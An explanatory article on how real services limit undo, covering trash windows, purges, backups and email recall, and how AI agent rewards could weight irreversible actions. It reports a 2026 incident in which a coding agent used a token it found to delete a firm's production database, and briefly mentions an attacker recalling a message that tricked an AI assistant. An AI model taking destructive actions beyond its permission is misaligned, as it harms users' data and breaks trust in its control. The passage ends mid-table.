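# How real software limits undo, and how to weight the reversibility of AI agents' actions accordingly

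## What does it mean to undo an action, and why is yes or no too coarse an answer?

Undoing an action in software means returning the affected data, money or messages to their earlier condition, or as close to it as the service allows. Most services limit this. For example, a deleted file stays recoverable for a set number of days, and an administrator can often restore what an ordinary user cannot. These limits now matter to developers of AI systems that delete files, send messages and move money for people, because they must decide during training how heavily each kind of mistake should count.

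Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A tool call is one request an agent sends to make a service do something, such as delete a file. The request goes to an endpoint, which is one specific operation the service offers to programs. A service may have several endpoints for what a person would call the same task.

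Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The attempts take place in a simulated training environment. In a survey of the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain explain that an environment consists of the actions the model can take and the context that determines their effects. Some environments imitate real products, such as Airbnb and Excel.

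A reward can ignore recoverability altogether. The formula in *EnvFactory* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, is in simplified notation

R = α·T + (1 − α)·S − γ·L

where T measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference sequence, S measures whether the final database matches the intended one, L penalises needlessly long sequences, and α and γ set the weights. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer record, the final database differs from the intended one. No term separates a record that its owner could restore in a minute from one that is gone for good.

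A designer has reason to distinguish actions by how far they can be undone. Somebody who finds a wrong sentence in a shared document can usually put the old one back, but a wrong deletion may destroy the only copy, and a wrong payment may go to a stranger who has already spent it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, calls the hazard asymmetric because one irreversible mistake can wipe out hours of correct work and no later reasoning can repair it. If the reward treats all errors alike, training gives the agent no more reason to check an account number than a comma. But if every deletion carries a heavy penalty, the agent may learn to avoid deleting things even when that is the task, and will then leave work unfinished or ask permission to clear out temporary files.

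### Why the label "irreversible" is hard to assign

To penalise irreversible mistakes more than reversible ones, we first need to define which tool calls are reversible. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, calls an action reversible if some further sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. In a planning problem, the designer has written down all the actions and what they change, so whether an action is reversible has a definite answer. In deployed software, the answer depends on facts that the call itself does not contain.

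Anthropic had its model Claude sort a large sample of its customers' tool calls this way. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude had to judge each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell which calls acted on real systems and which were tests. Whether an action can be undone often depends on things that a single call doesn't show, such as a backup or a mail setting that holds outgoing messages for half a minute.

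A tool's name is also not enough to determine whether its action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested closing a browser tab that held unsaved text. When they reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed into a rich editor, which allows formatting, and all three restored text when the web page had saved every change. The automation methods differed between browsers, so the experiment cannot establish that the browsers alone caused the difference, but the results are enough to rule out a single label for "close tab".

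People who assign such labels also disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings on a five-level scale for 536 tools. Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter. A review by one co-author cannot establish an error rate, but some of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether an outsider had already seen the result, which the label "reversible" doesn't specify.

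### Four ways in which software provides undo

A service can allow undo by delaying an action's effect. Gmail lets users cancel a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after pressing Send, depending on their setting, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. If they cancel in time, nobody has received the message, so there is nothing to repair.

When someone moves a file to a trash folder, the service marks it as deleted but keeps the data for a set time. Engineers call this a soft delete. The file no longer appears in its usual folder, but removing the mark undoes the deletion. The service later removes the data for good, which engineers call a purge.

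Restoring a saved state can undo changes that no trash folder catches, such as bad edits to a document. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Restoring a saved copy can also destroy work people did after it was saved. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time, even though the file then matched its original contents exactly.

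When the earlier state can't be restored, it may still be possible to compensate with a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a study of agents whose instructions change while they work, gives the examples of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee and sending a correction after an email. The idea comes from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the "saga", a long operation built from steps that further steps can compensate for if something fails. Microsoft's guidance on the pattern warns that compensation must reach every data store the original operation changed, and may have to follow rules specific to the business. A travel agency's refund rules are one example.

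Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning can avoid the work of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, so it is not much of a finding, but it suggests that the way to reduce that work is through the design of the tools and the choice of action beforehand.

Kang and colleagues turn differences of this kind into a score between 0 and 1 for each step of a possible undo:

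- An exact inverse scores w, a weight for the confidence of the person who wrote the rule.
- An undo that works only while some condition holds scores w as long as it does, and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step scores 0.

A sequence of steps takes the score of its weakest step. Suppose w is 0.9 for cancelling a ticket and the loss is 0.2. The score is then 0.72, so the system would refuse the booking in its strict setting, which blocks anything below 0.80. This improves on yes or no, but an exact, free undo would also score 0.72 if the rule's writer were only moderately sure of it (w = 0.72). The score also omits whom to call to undo the action and the deadline for doing so.

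### The undo record

An undo record describes the undo of one action and lists those facts separately, in seven fields. The table below fills in the fields for a simple case in which an agent working through the owner's account has moved a Google Drive file to the trash. The entries follow Google's developer guide and user help pages as of December 2026.

| Field | What it records | A file in the Google Drive trash |
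|---|---|---|
| Route | The operation that reverses the action | Set the file's "trashed" property to false, or choose Restore in the web version |
| Who may use it | The person or program with the authority | The owner, or a program acting for the owner |
| Window | How long after the action the route works | 30 days |
| Conditions | What else must be true | Nobody has emptied the trash or permanently deleted the file |
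| Chance of success | How often the route works when all of the above holds | Google's guide gives no rate; repeated trials can supply one |
| Cost | Money, labour and waiting | One further request; a possible delay when many files are involved |
| Residue | What stays changed after a successful undo | Any copies that other people made in the meantime |

A program can check part of this record itself. Google gives each file a "canUntrash" property, which is true if the current user can restore the file from the trash. Restoring a file leaves little residue because, as Google tells users, people the owner has shared it with keep their access until it is permanently deleted. These people are counterparties to the action. They may read, copy or build on its result, and undoing the action does not reverse what they have done with it.

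If the agent calls the delete endpoint instead, Google's reference page says the file is permanently deleted without being moved to the trash. The owner loses the 30 days that the trash allows, although most people would describe both calls as "deleting the file". A similar gap lay behind the deletion of a company's production database in April 2026. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting firm Railway carried out deletion requests from programs at once but gave users of its dashboard 48 hours to reconsider.

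If the file did go to the trash but a colleague spots the mistake, the colleague cannot restore it from the owner's trash and can only ask the owner or make a copy while access lasts. In a shared drive, where files belong to the drive and not to one person, anyone with at least the "fileOrganizer" role on the parent folder can restore the file, according to Google's *Method: files.untrash*.

The passage of time alone can have the same effect. On day 29 the owner can restore the file from the trash in a moment, but by day 31 Google has automatically deleted it. If the account belongs to an organisation, its administrator has another 25 days to recover the file, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. The administrator can't pick out one file, though, and has to restore everything deleted within a range of dates. The data may take several days to reappear,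 and the owner must then share the file again with everyone who needs it. A file in an organisation's account is therefore recoverable for about 55 days, but its owner can restore it only during the first 30. Google's help page describes files that have left the trash as "deleted forever", but also mentions that users may be able to recover them.

Whether any of these windows is long enough depends on the notice time, which is how long it takes someone who can reverse the mistake to notice it. Thirty days is more than enough for a report that a team opens daily, but of little use for a tax file that nobody looks at until spring.

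### Reversibility and severity

How bad a mistake is and whether it can be undone are separate questions. A thank-you note sent to the wrong colleague can't be undone once the colleague has read it, but nobody minds. If an agent moves a hospital ward's medication lists to the trash, the owner can restore them completely within minutes, but a patient may have been harmed in the meantime.

Anthropic's figures include a milder example from ordinary use. Claude rated the risk of tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 1.7 to a group that sends meeting reminders and 3.6 to a group that installs fixes in live web applications. The reminders scored lower but are harder to undo, because nobody can make the recipients forget them, whereas developers can often restore the previous version of an application. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons.

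The graded scales make the same distinction. Waghmare and Sufi do not use reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action can hurt people or waste their time before someone compensates for it. Kang and colleagues limit their score to recoverability, excluding overall safety and whether the user authorised the action. A penalty formula therefore needs severity as a separate input, in addition to any information from the undo record.

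### Undo rules as ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is an answer known independently of the system being tested, which developers can use to check that system. Real undo rules can serve as ground truth for whether an action is recoverable. For example, Google has published the rule for whether the owner of a trashed Drive file can restore it on day 20, and a tester can check it by trashing a file, waiting and trying to restore it. The answer does not depend on anyone's impression of how dangerous deletion is.

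Testing an undo matters because written claims about recovery can be wrong or incomplete. In a draft, Waghmare and Sufi rated Git's commit operation, which records a new version of code, as "restorable". When they ran the documented undo, it restored the files but lost the markers of a merge that was still in progress. They argue that people should state claims about recovery in a form that a test can refute, and specify the required authority, the saved information and the conditions. Claims should also be dated, because Google can change its 30-day period at any time, and agents trained in an environment built on the old figure would then learn the wrong rule.

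No rule of this kind measures harm. In Google Drive, a lunch menu and the only signed copy of a contract have the same undo record, down to the number of days. The designer has to find out from the people who use the files how much harm losing either one would do.

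## How long does deleted data stay recoverable?

Deleted data usually passes through several stages before a service destroys it, and at each stage fewer people can restore it. In SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files within an organisation, a deleted file first goes to the site's recycle bin, from which users can restore it. If someone empties that bin, the file moves to a second bin that only people with administrator or owner permissions can open. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*, the file can spend a total of 93 days in the two bins. Microsoft then keeps backups for another 14 days, during which an administrator can ask its support staff to restore the file, but after that nobody can recover it.

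Microsoft's support staff can use these backups only to restore a whole site collection, meaning a main site and everything under it. An organisation that wants one spreadsheet back may therefore have to revert a lot of other work to an earlier date.

Emptying the trash early shortens the recovery period in Google Drive but normally not in SharePoint. SharePoint counts its 93 days from the original deletion, so if a user empties the ordinary bin on day 2, an administrator can normally still restore the file until day 93. Google counts the 25 days it gives an organisation's administrator from the moment the item leaves the user's trash. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* sets out this rule for Gmail, and the same rule applies to Drive. If the owner of a Drive file empties the trash on day 2, the file stays recoverable for 27 days instead of about 55. An agent that deletes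 the wrong file and then empties the trash can therefore shorten the time available to recover it by about four weeks.

In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, the recovery period for a deleted message may not start for years. The message first goes to the Deleted Items folder, which has no time limit unless an administrator sets one. When the user deletes it from there, or presses Shift+Delete in any folder, it moves to a hidden folder. According to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*, the user then has 14 days by default to get it back, and an administrator can extend this to 30. If the user purges the message from the hidden folder too, an administrator can still find it until the period ends, as long as the single item recovery setting is on. Microsoft uses "soft delete" only for the move to the hidden folder, so the term does not always refer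 to the same stage of deletion.

### How a service delays a purge

Railway, the hosting company whose customer lost a database to an agent in April 2026, has published simplified code for its 48-hour undo window. The code deals with volumes, the virtual disks on which customers' databases keep their data. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how it handles a deletion made in the dashboard:

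1. The server checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if they have set one up.
2. It adds 48 hours to the current time and writes the result into the volume's "deletedAt" field. The data stays on the disk.
3. It emails the administrators, so that somebody who knows what the volume is for may notice.
4. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to pass.
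5. If someone cancels, it clears the field and restores the volume.
6. Otherwise it starts the purge, which destroys the data on the disk and then updates Railway's own records.

The timer has to keep working if a server crashes during the two days. Railway runs it on Temporal, a system that records every step of a long process and can resume the process where it stopped.

In the last step, Railway either erases the volume's entry from its records or leaves a tombstone, an entry marked as deleted. By then the data is gone, and the tombstone records only that the volume existed. Amazon's storage service S3 can also leave a marker in place of a deleted object, but S3 keeps the data, and removing the marker restores the object. No one can therefore tell from a tombstone alone whether the data is recoverable.

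The same Railway function skips the wait and deletes the volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay and identifies both the user and the change.

Deleted data can also remain stored after the customer can no longer recover it. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, allows for a recovery period of up to 30 days after a deletion request, according to a description it last updated in May 2024. Removing the data from its active systems generally takes about two months, and its backups may hold copies for up to 180 days. Google keeps those backups to rebuild its own systems after a disaster, so a customer cannot count on them to retrieve a file.

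One Google Cloud service, which answers plain-language questions about a company's data, keeps a deleted "data agent" for 30 days as a soft deletion. Programs can still list the agent during that time, but nobody outside Google can recover it, so entering 30 days in the undo record would be wrong.

### Current windows

Companies sometimes shorten these recovery windows and sometimes lengthen them. Google introduced a 30-day limit on Drive's trash on 13 October 2020, to match Gmail (Google, 2020). Microsoft removed a 30-day limit on Exchange Online's Deleted Items folder. Railway gave programs a 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions in spring 2026, according to its *Changelog #0288*.

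The recovery period also depends on the type of account. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*, deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days in personal accounts and 93 days in work or school accounts, unless an administrator has changed the setting.

In cloud object storage, customers largely choose how long deleted files stay recoverable. Google Cloud keeps deleted and overwritten objects for seven days by default, and customers can set any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the protection off. Nobody can purge a protected object early. Microsoft Azure lets customers choose from 1 to 365 days. Amazon S3 protects deleted objects through versioning, a setting that keeps old versions of each object. With versioning on, an ordinary delete request only adds a marker (AWS, *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*). Without it, Amazon generally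 cannot recover a deleted object (AWS, *Troubleshooting versioning*).

The table lists the recovery windows stated in the companies' documentation. Most of that documentation is undated, so a designer should check each figure before relying on it.

| Service and stage | Window | Who can restore | What starts the clock | What can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, trash | 30 days | Owner | Moving the file to the trash | Emptying the trash |
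| Gmail, trash (Google) | 30 days | User | Deleting the message | Deleting it permanently |
| Drive in an organisation, after the trash (Google) | 25 days | Administrator | Removal from the trash | Closing the user's account, which leaves 20 days |
| OneDrive, personal (Microsoft) | 30 days | User | Moving the file to the recycle bin | Emptying the bin |
| SharePoint, both bins (Microsoft) | 93 days | User, then administrator | The original deletion | An administrator's purge, or a full administrators' bin |
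| Exchange Online, hidden folder (Microsoft) | 14 days, extendable to 30 | User, then administrator | Removal from Deleted Items, or Shift+Delete | The folder reaching 20 GB, at the default setting |
| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default | Anyone with the permission to restore objects | Deleting or overwriting the object | Deleting the whole project |
| Amazon S3 with versioning (AWS) | No fixed limit | Anyone with the permission to remove the marker | No clock runs | A delete request that names the version |
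| Railway volumes | 48 hours | Project administrators | The deletion request | An instruction to delete at once |

Quotas can cut a recovery window short. When Exchange Online's hidden folder reaches its warning limit, the service purges the oldest items first. An agent that deletes a lot of mail can therefore push out messages that someone else deleted last week and still wants back. SharePoint also purges the oldest items from its administrators' bin when the bin is full.

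Deleting a whole project, which groups related resources, is harder to classify. According to Google Cloud's *User data deletion*, a customer can restore a deleted project for 30 days. But Google Cloud has published two different rules for the storage buckets inside it. According to one version of its guide, soft delete can't be used to restore them. According to another, a bucket with soft delete survives for its own window or the project's, whichever is shorter. Until someone tests which rule applies, an undo record should list the buckets as lost.

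Closing an employee's account can start a separate retention period. According to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*, OneDrive keeps the employee's files for a set period and emails the employee's manager a reminder seven days before it ends. The files then move to the administrators' recycle bin for 93 days.

### The endpoint sets the window

Gmail's API has two endpoints for removing a message. One moves it to the trash, where the user can restore it within 30 days. The other deletes it immediately. Google warns developers that this deletion can't be undone and recommends using the trash instead. An agent told to "delete the newsletter" could reasonably call either endpoint.

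Developers can prevent an agent from immediately and permanently deleting email, whatever it learned in training, by limiting its permissions. Before a program can use someone's mailbox, the user grants it a permission, which Google calls a scope. Google offers one that lets a program read, write, send and trash mail but not bypass the trash. Only the broadest scope allows immediate deletion, and Google asks developers to request it only if they need that ability.

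Google lets an organisation's administrators restore mail that someone permanently deleted within the past 25 days, so "cannot be undone" may be too strong for an organisation's account. Google's list of exceptions includes drafts and deleted spam but does not mention deletions by programs. Testers could check whether those are recoverable by deleting a message through the endpoint and asking an administrator to restore it.

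SharePoint similarly lets a program "recycle" a file, which puts it in the bin for up to 93 days, or "delete" it, which according to Microsoft purges it at once. After a purge, the 14 days of backups remain, with the same restriction to large restores. On S3, a delete request leaves a marker unless it includes a version number, in which case it permanently destroys that version.

An API call can also end the recovery period for files deleted earlier. The Google Drive API lets a program empty a user's whole trash in one request. If an agent does this to free up space, the owner can no longer restore anything deleted over the past 30 days, including files that other programs put in the trash by mistake. The penalty for that call should depend on what was in the trash.

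### The Railway and PocketOS case

On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer's database failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one through Railway's API, the interface for programs, but chose the one with the company's live data. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee answered that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently. The 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, where Railway queued the deletion and emailed a link to restore the volume. The employee did not mention any other copy.

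Eleven days later, an AI agent used the same endpoint at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a mismatch in login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume, which held the company's production data, meaning the data its customers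 were using.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old, and Crane spent the Saturday helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that the missing three months of data were permanently lost.

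On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that the API call had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all customers, including those who have not set up their own. He does not specify which copy Railway used, but the off-site backups are the likely source. Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions and began to delay the deletion of backups as well.

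Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token had too much authority. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that this option was not obvious when creating a token. A token limited to staging might have stopped the call.

The recovery does not make the call reversible. On 24 April PocketOS had no way to undo it, Railway had not promised one, and a Railway employee had told the earlier customer that such deletions were permanent. An undo record for that date should give the customer an undo window of zero and list a rescue by Railway as a separate route with an unknown chance of success. That route took about three days, which is a long time for a firm with customers waiting to collect their cars.

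Railway's new 48-hour window covers deleted volumes, but not data deleted from a volume that still exists. In May 2026 another customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the same rescue after a database command destroyed the tables inside a volume (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). According to a reply on the forum, the safeguards for deleted volumes did not apply because the volume was intact, and Railway could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups.

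### Why an untested backup is not an undo

Having a backup does not guarantee that anybody can restore it. PocketOS's backups were useless during the days when the company needed them. A test could have exposed the problem, but only if it simulated the loss of the original volume. If PocketOS had restored a backup to a new volume while the original was still in place, the restore would have worked, and the company would not have learned what happens when the original disappears.

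Restores can also fail or be incomplete. When an administrator restores a user's Drive files, Google stops the process if the account runs out of storage. Restored Gmail messages come back without deleted labels, so a sorted mailbox may come back unsorted. In Google's cloud storage, a customer who restores a deleted bucket through the programming interface gets it back empty and must restore the objects separately.

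The recovery window has to cover both the time it takes to notice a mistaken deletion and the time it takes to restore the data. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) gives a restore rate of about 10 million objects an hour, so a billion objects would take 100 hours, or just over four days. With the default window of seven days, the customer would have less than three days to notice the mistake and start the restore, which is why Google recommends a longer window for very large buckets.

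The undo record should list a restore's chance of success as unknown until someone has tested the restore under realistic conditions. The test also has to measure how long the restore takes, how old the recovered data is and what is missing from it.

### Why windows end

Keeping deleted data costs money. Google says files in the Drive trash still count towards the user's storage, so a user who runs short has a reason to empty it. Google Cloud charges for deleted objects until it purges them. If a program rewrites a terabyte of files every day, the default seven-day retention period will add about seven terabytes of old data to the bill. Google therefore suggests putting temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, turned it off for all the Google buckets on its platform, saying it was unnecessary there and cost customers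 extra. An agent deleting files in such a bucket uses the same endpoint as in any other bucket but has no window in which to undo the deletion.

Privacy law also limits how long companies can keep deleted data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. A company that kept everything forever in case of mistakes would struggle to comply. An earlier version of Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* cited privacy as the reason for not storing deleted email beyond the 25 days administrators have to restore it. Google Cloud commits to its customers that it will finish deleting their data within 180 days.

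Legal duties can also keep deleted data recoverable for longer. When a company expects a lawsuit, it can place a hold on a mailbox, and Exchange Online then stops automatically purging deleted messages. But a hold does not always let users undo a deletion. Google Vault, which also offers holds, lets users search for and export the retained messages but not restore them directly to the mailbox.

Backups make it hard to erase data promptly because one person's data may be stored in a large copy of many customers' data. Google Cloud can get around this by encrypting the data and destroying the key when the data is due for deletion. The backup still holds the encrypted data, but nobody can read it. An agent with access to encryption keys can therefore make data unrecoverable by destroying a key, even if every backup is intact.

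## Can a sent message be taken back?

A mail service can undo a sent message by holding it for a while before delivery ("undo send") or by removing it from the recipient's mailbox afterwards ("recall"). In a shared chat, the sender can often delete or edit the message for everyone. Unlike a trashed file, a delivered email sits in somebody else's mailbox, so whether the sender can remove it depends on the recipient's mail service and sometimes on the recipient's employer.

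### Holding a message before it leaves

After a Gmail user presses Send, Gmail displays "Message sent" and an Undo button while still holding the message. Clicking Undo in time reopens the message as a draft. The window is five seconds unless the user lengthens it (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the email cannot be recalled, according to *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the University of Michigan's guidance for its Gmail users.

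In Outlook, the delay depends on the version. Outlook.com can hold a message for up to 30 seconds if the user turns the option on. Outlook for Mac allows up to 120 seconds, which Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* describes as a delay, not true recall. In classic Outlook for Windows, a user can write a rule that keeps every outgoing message in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes. According to Engadget's *Why you shouldn't rely on Outlook's ability to recall emails*, the user has to keep Outlook open until the timer runs out, or the message won't be sent.

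Five seconds to undo a send is enough for someone who notices a missing attachment while pressing the button. It helps little when an agent sends the message, because few people check an agent's outgoing mail within seconds.

### Does a program get the same delay?

Agents often send mail through an API instead of the Send button that starts the delay. Gmail's API has one endpoint that sends a message directly and another that sends a saved draft. Google's *Create and send email messages* explains both and mentions no cancellation period, and the reference page for direct sending lists no setting for one. However, neither page explicitly states that Gmail ignores the user's Undo Send setting when a program sends the message.

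This omission suggests that the message is sent immediately. A tester could check by setting the delay to 30 seconds, sending one message from the Gmail website and one through each endpoint, and comparing the arrival times. Until someone does this, an undo record for either endpoint should give a window of zero.

Microsoft describes in more detail what happens when a program sends mail through Microsoft Graph, its API for Microsoft 365:

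1. Outlook saves the message in the sender's Drafts folder and returns the code 202, "Accepted", to the program.
2. Exchange Online copies the message into its delivery system.
3. It moves the original to Sent Items.
4. It applies the organisation's mail policies and sends a copy towards each recipient.

Microsoft explains that the program's part ends with the first step, and doesn't mention a pause for cancelling. The code 202 means only that the service has accepted the request, so an agent that receives it can't tell whether the message has arrived or is still on its way.

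Developers can add a delay themselves. *Send a delayed message*, a script from PnP, a community of Microsoft 365 developers, sets a later sending time through an older Outlook property. Graph's mail API has no such setting of its own, but Microsoft's *Deferred Properties* requires the server to apply the older property.

In both Gmail and Outlook, a developer can also give the agent a "send" tool that saves a draft, waits, and then sends the draft with a second call. Anyone with access to the mailbox can delete the draft during the wait. Two agents that use the same Gmail endpoint can have very different undo windows, depending on how their developers built the tool.

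### Recall within one organisation

Exchange Online can delete a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* and the company's original announcement describe the process:

1. The sender opens the message in Sent Items and chooses Recall Message. Outlook then sends a recall request to every recipient.
2. Exchange Online intercepts each request before it reaches the recipient and tries to delete the original from the recipient's mailbox.
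3. If it cannot do so at once, for example because the mailbox is temporarily unavailable, it keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
4. The sender receives a link to a report that lists the result for each recipient.
5. The message disappears from the recipient's mail application the next time the application synchronises with the mailbox.

An older version of message recall ran inside Outlook for Windows on the recipient's computer. It worked only if the recipient had Outlook open, had not read the message and had left it in the inbox. According to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*, Microsoft said in 2023 that 800,000 people a day tried to recall a message and that 40% of recalls succeeded.

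Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate of over 90% for the new version of message recall. It gives the old version's rate as 40% in a table and about 50% in the text. Microsoft based the comparison on several months of use by its own employees, so other organisations may see different results. Both versions covered only recipients inside the sender's organisation.

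The rate rose largely because recalls now run in the mailbox on Microsoft's servers instead of on the recipient's computer. A recall can now succeed whichever mail application the recipient uses, even if it is closed. The new version also searches subfolders and deletes messages that the recipient has already read.

The last of these changes makes the two rates hard to compare. A successful recall under the old system usually meant that the recipient had not read the message, but the new system can also count a recall as successful when it removes a message that the recipient has already read. Microsoft doesn't say how many of its successful recalls involve read messages, so a designer cannot use the 90% as the chance that a recall prevents disclosure.

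Exchange Online administrators control two limits on message recall that belong in the undo record. They can stop users from recalling messages that have been read, which the service otherwise allows. They can also set a maximum age for recallable messages, from 5 minutes to 10 years. The default is 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024). Before that update, there was no age limit.

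Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Outlook can recall a message that has been read. In August 2026, its help page for Outlook users still described recall as working only if the recipient hasn't opened the message. According to its page for administrators, the same statement in Outlook's recall window is out of date. The administrators' page is the better guide, and an organisation can check whether recall works on its own read messages by testing with two accounts.

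An agent may also be able to request a recall itself. In 2024 Microsoft offered an endpoint for this in a beta version of Graph, but it did not support using that version in live applications. The endpoint requires permission to read and change mail, so an agent with permission only to send mail could not use it to recall its own message.

Administrators can look up a recall in a log called message trace, but its status there is "Failed" even when the recall worked, because Exchange Online discards the recall request after processing it. The actual result is in a separate detail field. An automatic grader that checked only the status would count every successful recall as a failure.

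### Recall across organisations

Until summer 2026, a sender could not recall a message sent to another organisation, even if that organisation also used Exchange Online. On 10 July, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a feature that would let senders do this between tenants, which are organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. The feature is off by default, so the receiving organisation's administrator has to turn it on and add the sender's organisation to an allow list.

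If a supplier puts a manufacturer on its list, the manufacturer can recall messages from the supplier's mailboxes, but the supplier can do the same only if the manufacturer lists it too. If the sender's organisation is not on the recipient's list, the recall fails and the sender receives a notice that the other organisation does not permit it, according to Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust*.

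Microsoft planned to roll out cross-tenant message recall between mid-August and early September, and on 18 August it changed the feature's status on its public roadmap from "In development" to "Rolling out". Asböck (2026), in *Cross-tenant Message Recall in Exchange Online*, showed on 30 August the settings and a recall report that covered outside recipients, and expected the rollout to finish in September. Even after the rollout, a recall from an outside organisation fails until that organisation's administrator permits it. The undo record should therefore list such a recall as unavailable unless the administrator has confirmed the permission or a test recall has worked.

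Exchange Online's cross-tenant message recall does not reach other mail services. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026), someone who sends unencrypted confidential information to a Gmail or Proton address can do nothing about it.

### Deleting and editing in a shared chat

Workplace chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams keep each conversation on their own servers, and participants' apps display it from there. When the sender deletes a message, the server removes it from the conversation and the apps stop showing it. When the sender edits a message, the new text replaces the old and is usually marked as edited.

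WhatsApp stores messages on the participants' phones, so deleting one "for everyone" sends each phone an instruction to remove its copy. A phone that is switched off keeps the message until it reconnects. WhatsApp also leaves a notice in the conversation that the sender deleted something, which may prompt the others to ask what it was.

Chat services differ in who may delete or edit a message and for how long. In workplace chats, the administrator often decides. WhatsApp has changed its deadline for deletion more than once. An undo record for a chat message should therefore include the service's current time limit and the workspace's settings. Even a long time limit may not help much, because people often read chat messages within a minute, or see the text in a phone notification without opening the chat.

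### Why a successful recall may change nothing

A recall deletes a copy of the message, but the harm usually comes from what somebody learned by reading it. Once a competitor has read a price or an employee has seen a colleague's salary, deleting the email doesn't remove that knowledge. Disclosure is therefore part of what a recall leaves behind, and no mail service setting can reduce or reverse it.

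Other copies of a message may also survive a recall. Exchange Online can recall a message that a mailbox automatically forwarded to another mailbox in the same organisation, but not one that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, or any copy forwarded outside the organisation. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still appears in searches of the retained mail.

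The recipient may also have acted on the message. Suppose an agent tells a warehouse to ship an order to the wrong address, and the clerk ships it before the agent recalls the message. The recall doesn't stop the shipment, and it removes the clerk's record of why the order went there. Practical 365 says this loss of records may be why Microsoft long refused to allow recall between organisations. It adds that an attacker could send a message that tricks an AI assistant into giving a user false payment details, then recall the message to remove the evidence.

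A correction can be better than a recall when a message contains false information. Exchange Online does not tell recipients about a recall unless an administrator has turned on notifications, so someone who read the wrong meeting time may still believe it after the message disappears. A correction reaches them, but the sender has to admit the mistake. Recall is more useful for a confidential message that nobody has opened yet.

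### One message, three recipients

Suppose an agent works for a manufacturer that uses Exchange Online. At 10:00 it uses Graph, with no delivery delay, to send an internal list of customer discounts to a colleague in sales, an employee of a partner company and a customer with a Gmail address. The partner's administrator has put the manufacturer on the allow list. The colleague reads the message at 10:05, and the other two are in meetings. At 10:20 the sales manager notices the mistake and recalls the message.

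| | Colleague | Partner's employee | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Recall | Recall | None; the manager can only ask the customer to delete the message |
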